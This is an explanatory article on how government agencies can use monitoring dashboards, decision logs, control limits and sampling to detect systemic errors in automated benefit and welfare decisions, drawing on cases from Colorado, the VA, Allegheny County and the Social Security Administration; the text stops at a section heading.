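# Monitoring Dashboards for Finding Systemic Errors in Government Automated Decisions

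## What monitoring tools do, and why reviewing single cases misses systemic errors

Government agencies use software to decide, or to help staff decide, who receives a benefit, whom to investigate and who must repay money. A monitoring tool counts the decisions made with that software and compares the counts with the numbers the agency would expect if the software were working properly. It does not decide cases. A dashboard displays the results for staff. Agencies build these tools to find systemic errors, which are faults in rules, data, software or procedure that make many decisions wrong in the same way. Such a tool is sometimes called a "meta-tool", but that term has no settled meaning, and agencies more often speak of monitoring or quality assurance. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, used "quality assurance" in the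 title of its recommendation on the subject. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) introduces that recommendation.

Systemic errors differ from ordinary mistakes in scale. If programmers write a misreading of a rule into software, it affects every case in the state, not just the cases one clerk handles. Each result still looks routine to the person who handles it.

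### Which systems count

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that selects or scores cases for staff to act on. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), an early legal study of these systems, sorted those then in use by how they work. In a rules-based system, programmers write policy into "decision tables", and a rules engine applies them to the facts of a person's case. Data matching compares two or more databases and estimates how likely it is that two sets of personal details belong to the same person. Data mining searches large databases for patterns and correlations.

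In many of these systems, a person still carries out the last step. The US Federal Parent Locator Service, one of Citron's examples, compares federal and state databases to identify parents who owe child support. It sends the matches to state agencies, which federal law requires to act quickly. A state employee may open the collection case, but the match has already determined whom the state will pursue. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop for US officials, technologists, litigators and researchers, gives a starker example in which an automated system assigns an applicant a credit score of 580 and the programme's rule allows loans only above 580. A loan officer signs the refusal but has nothing left to decide.

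Some uses of software fall outside the definition. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, describe a range of systems for unemployment benefits, from optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text, to "auto-adjudication", in which no human reviews the claim. They want scrutiny to rise with the system's autonomy. Wei (2020), in *Creating Transparency and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems for Administrative Agencies*, uses a broader definition that includes systems that assist or replace tasks people used to do. The narrower definition seems better for legal safeguards, since few people need a hearing about how a document was scanned. The choice matters less for monitoring, because a scanner that misreads one digit in the income box can still produce thousands of wrong refusals, and a count of refusals will pick them up whatever caused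 them.

### Where a fault can enter

Suppose a woman applies to renew her household's food assistance. The input data are her answers on an online form and wage records the agency gets from elsewhere. A matching step links those records to her name. The system then uses coded rules or a statistical model to renew, reduce or stop the assistance, or to send her case to an investigator. The agency mails her a notice, a letter or message that tells a person about a decision, a debt, a suspension or a demand for evidence. She may appeal, and the payment continues or changes. A fault at any of these steps can affect everyone whose case passes through it.

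The data can be wrong before the system applies any rules. Some errors are ordinary, such as one person's age or job history being out of date, but a form can also produce the same wrong answer for a whole group. Citron reports that in 2005 the menu in Florida's online benefits application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, even though state law allowed such applications. The online form was the only way to apply, so eligibility workers could not overrule the omission.

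Bad matches attach the wrong person's record to a file. The parent locator service has wrongly identified people as owing child support, and some of them received no notice before the state took money from their wages.

Automated systems can also apply rules that misstate the law. Federal food stamp law at the time of Citron's article limited unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer who codes the three-month limit but leaves out the exceptions has, in effect, accidentally changed the law. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any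 federal or state law. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later article on the same problem, attributes such rules mostly to mistake or inattention.

A statistical model brings a different risk, because it can become inaccurate within a year of launch. Performance falls as conditions move away from those in the training data, which Martin and colleagues call data drift. Landau and colleagues cite the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when shopping habits changed so sharply that existing models of online purchasing stopped working. A fraud model trained on claims from a steady labour market could fail in the same way after mass layoffs. Models also make some errors even when they work as intended, so an agency has to know the normal error rate before it can recognise a higher one.

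Agencies send notices in batches from a common template. If the template omits the reason for a decision, nobody in the batch can tell what to contest. Participants in the 2024 workshop described appeal deadlines as short as ten days, which may run from the day the agency sent the letter rather than the day it arrived. A mailing delay could therefore use up the appeal period for thousands of people at once. If a request for evidence never arrives, the case can end in termination for failure to reply, and the file will show that the rule was applied correctly.

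An appeal can leave the original error uncorrected. Landau and colleagues describe "criteria displacement" in hearings about Medicaid care, where the legal test is medical necessity but a judge may ask only whether a nurse filled in the assessment correctly. Only 60 of the assessment's 286 questions affect the result, and the claimant does not know which. If a claimant needs two hours to get out of bed, the judge may treat that as irrelevant. Agencies should usually continue benefits while an appeal is pending, but participants said that agencies often fail to do so correctly.

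### Why one file does not show the fault

A fault that individual caseworkers are unlikely to notice can be obvious in an agency's totals. In a hypothetical agency, 200 caseworkers each handle 50 renewals a month, and 5 per cent of renewals normally end in termination. Each caseworker typically sees two or three terminations a month. If a fault wrongly terminates another 2 per cent of all renewals, each caseworker sees about one more, but chance alone commonly moves that count by one or two. Across the agency, monthly terminations rise from 500 to 700, whereas chance would typically move the total by only about 22 if cases vary independently. Real totals also change with seasons and policy, so the difference is rarely this clear, but the fault is still easier to see in the total than in one caseworker's cases.

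Reading the file more closely would not help much, because the caseworker can compare the recorded income with the payslip, but the rule that turned income into a refusal is in the code. In Colorado, years into the repair effort, people still could not readily tell whether an error came from a mistaken fact or a wrongly translated rule. Citron suspects that the invalid rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic. The state's aggregate error rate for food stamp decisions, however, rose from about 2.93 per cent before the system's launch to 7.42 per cent in the following year, against a national rate of 5.48 per cent.

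Frontline staff can notice that a system is making errors. Colorado's eligibility workers did, and they entered fictitious data to get around the errors. This may have helped individual claimants, but it also left false records that anyone looking for the fault later would have had to sort out.

Patterns of error tend to become visible when someone sees many cases together. After Idaho adopted a new tool for setting Medicaid home-care budgets in 2011, the state's legal aid office received repeated calls from people whose budgets had dropped without explanation. No single call could have shown a systemic error, but the office could suspect one because it received all the calls. A monitoring tool is meant to let the agency see its own decisions together in the same way, so that it can find such errors earlier and, preferably, without a lawsuit.

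### The parts of a monitoring tool

Monitoring starts with a decision log. For each case, the log records the inputs, the version of the rules or model, the output, the notice, the result of any later challenge, and any override, which is a staff decision that departs from the system's output. The benefits systems that Citron examined in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and law behind each step. Landau and colleagues ask for version control and thorough records so that an agency can reproduce a contested decision. Monitoring uses the same records.

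The agency uses the log to calculate indicators, which are numbers it tracks over time, such as terminations per 1,000 renewals. One common indicator is the reversal rate, the share of challenged or re-examined decisions that reviewers change. This rate means little unless the agency states which group it examined, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone who receives a decision.

Each indicator needs a baseline of its normal level and variation, estimated from a period that the agency has reason to believe was sound. Colorado's error rate before the launch could serve as a baseline. A fault present since the first day of a programme is harder to detect because it becomes part of what looks normal.

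The dashboard sends an alert when an indicator passes its control limit, a value that ordinary variation alone is unlikely to exceed. The alert does not show why the indicator changed. For example, terminations may have doubled because of a coding error, or because the legislature tightened the rules last month.

To investigate an alert, staff take a sample of the cases behind it and work through them again from the original evidence. Agencies can also check decisions without waiting for an alert. In a random-sample review, staff fully re-examine randomly chosen decisions to estimate the true error rate. Martin and colleagues recommend a version called "human alongside the loop", in which the agency regularly sets aside a random sample of the system's outputs and checks them for correctness and fairness. They add that staff who keep deciding cases themselves do not lose the ability to do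 so. The agency needs to define in advance what counts as an error. Colorado's state auditor found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications, a figure that cannot be measuring the same thing as the 7.42 per cent error rate for decisions.

Someone must be responsible for acting on what monitoring finds. Wei proposes that each agency have a chief data officer to oversee automated decision systems. Whoever is responsible needs the authority to stop the system, or at least quick access to someone who has it. A newspaper reported Colorado's cancer rule in May 2005, but the state didn't correct it until March 2007, 22 months later.

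The last part is repair, which includes correcting past cases as well as fixing the code. The agency conducts a look-back, a search of past records for everyone the fault affected, so that it can correct their cases. It then restarts the system in stages, beginning at low volume and running extra checks before each increase.

### Appeals against aggregate quality control

American law has mostly relied instead on giving each person notice and a hearing. These became the standard protection after *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court extended court-like procedures to people facing the loss of welfare benefits. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and colleagues describe the premise of this approach, which is that agencies would decide more accurately if individuals had the procedural rights that litigants have in court. They find that agencies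 have struggled to achieve that accuracy in mass adjudication.

One reason is that appeals depend heavily on the claimant. Landau and colleagues list confusing procedures, burdensome paperwork, and time away from work or caregiving as obstacles to an appeal. In Arkansas there is one legal aid attorney for every 18,000 people poor enough to qualify. Few people overcome these obstacles, and the workshop summary gives a success rate of under 5 per cent for those appeals. The summary cites no data for this figure and the workshop kept its speakers anonymous, so it is best read as a practitioner's estimate. A low success rate could mean that most of the decisions were right, or that "criteria displacement" hearings fail to find the wrong ones. The workshop's account supports the second reading for at least some Medicaid cases.

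When a claimant wins an appeal, the agency changes that claimant's outcome but leaves the system in place. A hearing reviews a single decision, whereas adopting an automated tool is like making a general rule, so hearings may be a poor way to find the tool's systemic errors.

Citron also argues that courts would probably refuse expert testimony on how a benefits system reaches its results because of its cost. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of extra procedure against the government's burden. Such testimony is very expensive, and will nearly always look too expensive when compared with one person's monthly food assistance. But the cost of deciphering the system is incurred only once, while the benefit recurs in every wrong decision that the expert's finding would correct. Case-by-case weighing leaves out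 most of that benefit. Hearing officers also tend to presume that the computer is right, a presumption the expert would have had to overcome. For these reasons, she proposes a structured model of quality control that can "partially replace" adversarial procedures.

Martin and colleagues make a further argument against rights-based regulation. If many claimants opt out of automated review, the agency must run two adjudication systems, and everyone waits longer. Human review is also unreliable. In 2022, nearly half of the denials in the main US food assistance programme involved an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice. Martin and colleagues object to requiring the same set of procedures for every use of AI, however minor. They accept that extensive protections may suit a fully autonomous system such as the one in Michigan that falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants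 of fraud. A contribution to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues that testing and error rates should be a central part of what due process means.

An agency that uses a dashboard still needs appeals. Suppose a random-sample review finds that 98 per cent of decisions are correct. A claimant wrongly denied food assistance in the other 2 per cent gets no help from the review unless her case was in the sample. She often knows the decisive fact about her case, which aggregate data doesn't contain. The agency also chooses its own indicators and baselines, and it may prefer not to look for errors. In Idaho, the plaintiffs had to fight for the budget formula, which the state claimed as a trade secret, and then for the data behind it, before a federal court held in 2016 that the system fell below the constitutional minimum. A well-argued appeal can also expose a rule that was wrong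 from the start, which may never trigger an alert.

Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue in *The New Due Process* that institutions must monitor and improve their systems to reduce error at scale, in addition to giving people an opportunity to be heard. They take the idea of a monitoring duty from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote in 1974 of a "management side" of due process. They also argue that the law should still require adversarial procedures where people can actually use them. Their subject is state civil courts, where tenants and debtors without lawyers face institutions that have them, so the argument applies to benefit agencies only by analogy.

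Appeals and monitoring also depend on each other. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track the volume and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system and is a good reason to investigate. A low rate is weak evidence that the system works, especially if faulty notices leave people unaware of what they could contest. Granting an appeal corrects one case, but if the agency also records which rule, record or letter was at fault, it can check whether several appeals share a cause.

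## Which patterns to watch for, and how an alert is calculated

Esra Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets on disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits. She found that automated decisions departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the limits of a system distorted the translation of statutes into code. Staff who see only a change in the counts have to work out which of these causes produced it. Nearly every suspicious pattern also has an innocent explanation, so before the first alert arrives, the agency should list both the faults and the innocent causes that could produce each pattern.

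### Spikes, and shifts inside a steady total

Suppose an agency that normally sends 10,000 notices a week sends 14,000. The software may be applying a rule to people outside its scope, a matching step may be attaching the wrong records to files, or a batch may have run twice. But a large group of renewals may also have fallen due that week, or staff may have cleared a backlog. Staff can rule out some of these quickly. If the number of notices per renewal is unchanged, the agency had more renewals. If the number of notices has risen but the number of people receiving them has not, a batch probably ran twice. A spike that starts on the day of a software release is more suspicious than one that starts on the day a new law takes effect, although programmers may also have coded the new law wrongly.

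A fault can also change the reasons given in notices while barely changing the total. Most systems attach a reason code to each decision, a short label such as "income too high" or "no reply". In an invented example, 300 of the 10,000 weekly notices carry the code for "no reply". The agency then changes the format in which it sends addresses to its printing contractor, some requests for evidence go astray, and the code appears on 600 notices. The number of people losing benefits for not replying has doubled, but the total has grown by only 3 per cent, to 10,300, an increase few managers would question.

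Staff can split the counts by office and by group of claimants as well as by reason. If the count changes in one office but not the others, the cause is more likely to be local, perhaps a misread instruction or a faulty scanner. If it changes in every office on the same day, the offices probably share a cause. A change in one language or age group may come from a form or data source that only this group uses. Changes that don't come from errors mostly have administrative causes, such as a reorganisation that moved cases between offices. Staff can look for these by checking whether another count fell by the same amount. If "no reply" rises by 300 and "incomplete form" falls by 300, staff may have started using a different label for the same decisions.

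### Falls and silence

Fewer appeals may mean that decisions have improved or that the appeal form no longer loads. Activity also falls on public holidays and after a deadline that led people to apply early.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lost claims for years without noticing. Veterans can apply for disability compensation on its website, VA.gov, which is meant to pass each claim to a separate system where staff process it. About 32,000 claims, some from 2018, never reached that system. The website gave applicants no warning. VA told Congress about the fault in January 2023 and, according to the chairman of the congressional subcommittee that investigated it, took seven months to write to the veterans.

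A weekly total would hardly have revealed the loss. NewsNation's *Thousands of veterans' disability claims delayed, some for years* quotes a department spokesman who put the loss at about half of 1 per cent of all claims submitted. If VA lost the claims evenly over five years, it lost about 120 of roughly 25,000 each week, which is less than the 160 or so by which chance alone would typically move a total of that size. Some of the losses date from the year VA relaunched the site, so there may have been no unaffected period to use as a baseline.

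VA would have done better to compare the number of claims veterans submitted with the number that reached either the processing system or a person who could deal with them. The two counts should match once staff allow for claims in transit. VA couldn't easily make this comparison. At a September 2023 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining VA.gov* (2024), the department's chief technology officer, Charles Worthington, said that staff could not readily trace a transaction from the website into the older systems behind it. He suggested that a single accented letter could have caused one of those systems to refuse a claim. But the website had kept a log of every form, so staff could rebuild the lost claims.

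Staff found another fault on the site in September 2023, when they noticed about 900 fewer online appeals than normal and discovered that a page of the appeal form would not load. In written evidence, *Statement of Kurt DelBene* (2023), VA's chief information officer estimated that the broken page may have affected about 3,152 veterans. Comparing forms submitted with forms received would not have caught this, because these veterans could not submit the form. An agency needs to watch for unexpected falls in submissions as well as check that submitted forms arrive.

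VA then put 56 automatic monitors on one display, which it called a "watch tower". In December 2023 the monitors covered 80 per cent of the site's most important features. A dashboard now showed how often transfers to the next system succeeded for each benefit application form. VA also added a backup that turns a claim into a PDF if its transfer fails and sends it to the central mail portal, where staff handle it as though the veteran had posted it.

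Under the new procedure, a government employee must know about any significant issue within 24 hours of its detection. This would not have helped the 32,000 veterans much, because nobody detected the fault for years. What the monitors cover matters more. The Department of Veterans Affairs now expects teams working on its mobile app to set up a dashboard before they release a new feature, according to its *Monitoring and alerting requirements*. The dashboard should track responses, delays and traffic volume. These measures can reveal a broken connection, but not a claim that arrives safely and then gets the wrong decision.

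### Reversals

A wrong rule or a bad data source could raise the reversal rate, but so could a court ruling that changed the law, or a legal aid office that began to represent people with strong cases.

The reversal rate can also rise without an increase in successful appeals. Suppose reviewers normally decide 200 appeals a month and reverse 40 decisions, a rate of 20 per cent. If confusing new letters discourage 100 people with weak cases from appealing, reviewers may still reverse 40 decisions, but the rate will be 40 per cent. The dashboard should therefore show the numbers of appeals and reversals next to the rate. The grounds for reversal also matter, because staff learn little about the software from reversals based on a claimant's new evidence, whereas thirty reversals for the same misapplied rule are a strong reason to investigate it.

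### Overrides

A sudden rise in overrides may mean the system has started producing results that don't fit the evidence in the files. It may also mean that policy has changed and programmers have not yet updated the system, in which case the overrides are correct and the agency should expect them. If staff almost never override the system, it may be very accurate, or they may have stopped checking. A random-sample review can distinguish between these two explanations. If reviewers find that 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and staff override only 0.1 per cent, staff are letting nearly all the errors through.

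Staff can also correct wrong outputs one at a time without anyone noticing the fault in the system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to "screen in" for investigation. From August 2016 a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each referral. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool displayed the referral as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The county later discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

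The researchers calculated the score each referral should have had and compared it with the displayed score and the worker's decision. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, starting before the tool's launch, and excluded calls that the county had to investigate by law. Workers screened in 66 per cent of all referrals displayed as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the correct score would not have made mandatory. They also caught scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those with an underestimated score and about 30 per cent of the rest.

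Workers overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34 per cent of all mandatory labels, so overrides do carry information about faults. But a dashboard might not have picked it up here. If one label in ten were mistaken, the overall override rate would rise by only about one percentage point, whereas with 200 such referrals a month, chance would typically move the rate by more than three points. A weekly count of zeros in each input would have been a more direct test, because the broken queries returned zeros where the records held other values.

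The workers had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had done the job before the tool existed. Staff elsewhere may lack these advantages, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. The study was also retrospective, and its "correct" score is only what the model would have estimated from the right inputs, not a measure of whether a child was in danger.

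These results come from a version of the tool that the county replaced after November 2018. Allegheny County (2019) reported changes to the tool's predictors, its modelling method and the policies for its use. According to the county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the tool is still in use. Research on it continues, particularly on racial disparities, about which the Associated Press raised concerns in 2022. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) examine these disparities in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*; two of the three helped to develop the tool.

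More recent evidence suggests that an agency should calculate override rates separately for low, middle and high scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If workers ignore a score, a decision that departs from it isn't evidence that they thought the score was wrong.

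A dashboard is of little use if managers don't consult it, as VA's experience with overrides shows. VA's rating software warns claims processors when a decision appears to break a rule, and they can override the warning by entering a justification. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined 244 of the estimated 50,800 overrides that staff made during a six-month period in 2024. The software included a summary dashboard, but managers and quality teams in the regional offices were not using it to oversee overrides, and some staff did not know the software had oversight tools. Each report covered only 90 days. The dashboard counted overrides that staff had reversed before finishing the case, and it did not show whether anyone had reviewed an override. One office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review. VA is testing a replacement,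 which it aims to complete by the end of December 2026.

The share of unjustified overrides also varied widely by type of warning, which the total did not show. Only about 660 of the 50,800 overrides were of warnings about unnecessary medical re-examinations, but 75 per cent of those were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. The figure was 36 per cent for the roughly 25,900 overrides of warnings about "pyramiding", which means rating the same symptoms twice. In these cases, the warnings were often right and staff were wrong to override them. VA had never published guidance on what a valid justification should contain, so the reasons staff wrote down were of limited use for working out why they had overridden the software.

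### Impossible records, calls and penalties

Some records can't be true, such as a benefit that ends before it begins or a parent who is younger than the child. The expected number of such records is zero, so staff don't need a control limit and can look into the first one they find. The usual innocent cause is a placeholder, such as a date of 1 January 1900 that an old system entered whenever the real date was missing. Even a placeholder does harm if a rule uses it to calculate someone's age. The zeros in Allegheny County were harder to spot because zero is a possible value for one family and only becomes suspicious when far too many families have it.

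Calls are often the earliest sign, since people can phone on the day a letter arrives, whereas an appeal may take months. Calls also rise after press coverage, a planned mailing or a website failure. In the United Kingdom, there is a weekly series of calls about Child Benefit suspensions based on travel data. The content of calls can be more useful than their number, as VA found when its systems failed to process online requests to add or remove a dependant. VA noticed some rejected requests in August 2021, and staff began to work through a list of them by hand, believing the list was complete. In January 2023, its call centres reported veterans with the same problem who were not on the list. VA estimated in September 2023 that the wider fault had affected about 56,000 veterans. After it analysed every electronic submission since 2011, the number exceeded 81,000. Some of these veterans had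 been underpaid and others overpaid.

An unexplained rise in penalties collected may mean that a fraud system is accusing innocent people, or that people are losing by default because they never received the accusation. The legislature may also have raised the penalties, or the agency may have gained a new power to take old debts from tax refunds. Staff should separate new penalties from collections on old ones, then check how many of the new penalties followed a case in which the accused person never replied. Managers may be slow to investigate because extra revenue looks like success. The rise is also a late sign of error because it appears only after the agency has collected the money.

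### Setting the control limit

To judge whether a count is unusually high, staff first need to choose a denominator, normally the number of times the event could have happened. If renewals rise from 20,000 one month to 30,000 the next and terminations rise from 1,000 to 1,500, the rate remains 50 per 1,000 renewals. Dividing terminations by the whole caseload would make the second month look alarming.

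The denominator should be a number that the fault cannot change. If VA had divided the claims it processed by the claims that reached its processing system, the lost claims would have been missing from both numbers and the success rate would have looked perfect. The total number of notices is also a poor denominator for a single reason code, because a fault that doubled the count for every code would leave each code's share the same.

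Suppose the agency in the invented example has 100,000 open cases. Its baseline rate, *u*, is 300 "no reply" notices a week divided by 100,000 cases, or 0.003 per case. The number of cases is *n*. Statisticians often treat counts of independent, fairly rare events as following a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The expected count is *nu*, so its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far chance moves it, is √(*nu*). Dividing by *n* gives the standard deviation of the rate, √(*u*/*n*). The conventional upper control limit lies three standard deviations above the baseline:

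upper limit = *u* + 3√(*u*/*n*)

In the example, √(0.003/100,000) is about 0.000173, and three times that is about 0.00052. The limit is therefore about 0.00352 notices per case, or 352 notices for 100,000 cases. The agency sent 600 notices, about 17 standard deviations above the baseline. The same formula gives a limit of 10,300 for all notices combined. The agency sent exactly 10,300 that week, so the total does not exceed its limit.

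The lower limit, *u* − 3√(*u*/*n*), detects falls. It does not work for small counts, because if the expected count is below nine, the limit is negative and even a week with no events will not cross it. If an office normally receives four appeals a week, staff could combine four weeks, which gives an expected count of 16 and a lower limit of 4. Four weeks with no appeals would then trigger an alert.

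Reversal rates need a slightly different formula because reviewers can reverse each decision only once. If the normal reversal rate is *p* and *n* appeals have been decided, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a normal rate of 20 per cent and 400 decided appeals, the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, and the upper limit, three standard deviations above the normal rate, is 26 per cent.

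These formulas assume that cases vary independently around a stable rate, which is often untrue in government work. An agency may print letters in batches, or one change in a family's circumstances may lead to three notices. Staff can test the assumption by calculating the standard deviation of the weekly counts in the baseline period. For an average of 300, the Poisson formula predicts a standard deviation of about 17. If the observed figure is 40, ordinary weeks will exceed the limit of 352 about one time in ten, and staff will soon start ignoring the alerts. The simplest remedy is to use the observed figure, which raises the limit to 300 + 3 × 40, or 420. The jump to 600 still triggers an alert, but a rise to 400 no longer does. If much of the variation is seasonal, comparing each week with the same week in earlier years may allow a tighter limit.

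Large totals make this problem worse. The Poisson limit for 10,000 notices is only 3 per cent above the average, and a public holiday can change an office's workload by more than that.

### False alarms and missed faults

If a stable indicator varies roughly normally, about 0.27 per cent of its values will fall more than three standard deviations above or below the average by chance. At this threshold, an agency that checks one indicator weekly can expect a false alarm about once in seven years. Splitting every count by office, reason and age group soon produces 200 indicators. Checking them all weekly means 10,400 checks a year and about 28 false alarms.

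Twenty-eight investigations a year may be acceptable if each takes an hour, but not if each takes a week. Moving the limit to four standard deviations would reduce the number to less than one a year, but the agency would take longer to notice small faults. Even the three-standard-deviation limit is slow to catch these. If a fault raised the "no reply" notices from 300 to 330 a week, instead of to 600, the count would exceed the limit of 352 in only about one week in nine. By then the agency would probably have sent more than 200 wrong notices. Adding up four weeks at a time works better for small faults. The expected total is 1,200, and the faulty system would produce about 1,320, which is above the limit of about 1,304.

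It seems sensible to accept more false alarms where mistakes do the most harm. An agency might keep the tighter limit for terminations and fraud findings and use a looser one for changes of address. For the less urgent indicators, it can also require two high weeks in a row, which removes almost all chance alarms but delays real alerts by a week.

Agencies might instead train a model to identify individual wrong decisions. In *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022) tested seven models on 16 years of US audit data. All were relatively poor at finding underpayments, which include wrongly denied claims. Giving underpayments more weight made the best model considerably better at finding them, but worse at recognising overpayments and correct payments. The tests predate the current generation of AI models,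 which may do better. A control limit, by contrast, can detect a rise in wrongful denials without recognising any particular denial as wrong.

### Allowing for delay

Reversals arrive long after the decisions they correct. If staff count reversals in the month when reviewers make them, the figure for June mixes decisions from January with decisions from May, and a fault that began in May hardly affects it. Staff should instead group cases by the date of the original decision or notice. They can then compare groups over the same length of time, for example by the share of each month's terminations that reviewers reversed within 30 days. Without a fixed period, the most recent group will tend to look best because most of its appeals are still pending.

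Whether staff group reversals by the month of the termination or the month of the reversal can decide whether anyone finds the fault. Suppose an agency terminates 1,200 cases a month, and reviewers eventually reverse 120 of them, 20 in each of the following six months. Each calendar month then has about 120 reversals, drawn from six months of terminations, and the upper limit is about 153. If a faulty data file doubles the reversals for only one month's terminations, the calendar count rises to 140 for six months and stays below the limit. If staff group the cases by month of termination, the faulty month has 40 reversals after one month, compared with an expected 20 and a limit of about 33. They get an alert five months before the last of those appeals is over, and they know which month's terminations to examine.

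To find the cause, staff also need old versions of the software and its rules. In November 2023 the VA Office of Inspector General received an allegation that a VA calculator gave wrong results for several combinations of severe disabilities, which could lead to underpayments. The office's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) reports that an official could not say when the defects first appeared in the calculator, because what he needed for a comparison was no longer available. Without a start date, an agency can't tell how far back to look for people it has underpaid.

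### Confirming an alert with a sample

The random sample that staff re-examine after an alert can be small. If a fault is present in 5 per cent of cases, the chance that 59 randomly chosen cases are all free of it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or just under 5 per cent. A sample of 59 therefore has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case with the fault. The same chance requires 14 cases if the fault is present in 20 per cent of them, and 299 if it is present in 1 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault, which may not happen if the reviewer sees only the same screen as the original caseworker.

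Staff should sample from the group that caused the alert. In the invented example, about half of the 600 "no reply" notices are wrong, so checking five of those 600 at random would give a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong notice. Checking 59 from all 10,300 notices would give only about an 83 per cent chance, because less than 3 per cent of them are wrong. Standing random samples, like the one US states draw every month for food assistance, do not depend on an alert.

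One wrong decision may be an ordinary mistake, so staff need to find out whether several wrong decisions share a cause. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of how common a fault is. If 3 of 59 sampled cases have the fault, the best estimate is 5 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 per cent.

A sample with no errors also leaves doubt about the cases outside it. The VA Office of Inspector General found no unwarranted overrides among 46 that did not involve re-examinations or pyramiding, and concluded that all of the estimated 24,100 such overrides were warranted. If the 46 are treated as a simple random sample, the result is compatible with an error rate as high as 6 per cent, or about 1,500 overrides.

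Of those 46 overrides, 24 concerned the "evaluation builder", a calculator that suggests how severe a disability is. VA's Compensation Service had also reviewed overrides, focusing on this calculator, and judged only about 64 per cent of them accurate. If that rate held for all such overrides, the chance of finding no errors in 24 drawn at random would be roughly 1 in 45,000, so luck is not a credible explanation for the difference. The two sets of reviewers may have covered different periods, chosen their cases differently, or meant different things by "warranted" and "accurate".

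## United States: how Social Security used appeal records to find recurring errors

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to Americans who are unable to work, and people decide the claims. A state agency makes the first decision. A claimant who loses can usually ask for a reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a review by SSA's Appeals Council, and can finally go to federal court. The judges decided roughly 800,000 cases a year, according to *Achieving Greater Consistency* (2013), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). At that volume, human judges can cause systemic errors too, because a misunderstanding many of them share can produce thousands of decisions with the same mistake. From 2008, the Appeals Council used its records of appeals to look for such mistakes.

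Grant rates varied suspiciously between judges. Some granted benefits to nearly everyone who came before them, and about a dozen granted fewer than 10 per cent of claims, although cases should have reached them at random. *Social Security Disability* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, still found differences between judges after allowing for characteristics of the claimants, judges and hearing offices.

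SSA's own quality reviews reported a high accuracy rate, but they used a national sample of decisions too small to include even one case a year from every judge. Ray and Sklar, then senior officials in the hearings and appeals system, distrusted this rate because it hardly changed from year to year, even though new policies, new training and staff turnover should have affected accuracy (*An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program*, 2019).

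### From written notes to coded reasons

When a claimant appeals, an analyst reads the judge's decision and recommends what the Appeals Council should do. The Council may leave the decision alone, replace it, or send it back to a judge (a "remand"). Before 2008, analysts wrote most of their reasoning as free text on many different forms, so nobody could easily count how often a given mistake occurred.

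The law already divided each disability decision into five questions. The judge asks whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches a listed condition, whether the claimant could do a previous job, and whether the claimant could do any other job. Before the last two questions, the judge must decide the claimant's "residual functional capacity", the most the person can still do, such as how much weight they can lift. Members of the Council mapped every permitted route through these questions and identified about 2,000 types of decision. They then wrote questions to help analysts check whether a judge had followed a permitted route. Programmers built these analyst questions into the Council's case management system as the Appeals Council Analysis Tool, which went live in March 2008.

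An analyst might once have written, to use an invented example, that the judge "did not really deal with the doctor's letter". With coded answers, the analyst records a standard reason, such as failure to explain the weight given to a medical opinion. Staff can then count how often that reason occurs across every case and link each occurrence to the judge who made the decision. Over the next two years, the Council extended the tool to cases that federal courts had sent back and to decisions that nobody had appealed.

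The appeals office also obtained direct access to the underlying data, which few other managers at SSA had. Its staff had to clean the data first because some fields were incomplete, some contained typing errors, and in others a later value had overwritten the original.

### From a pattern to a review or a new rule

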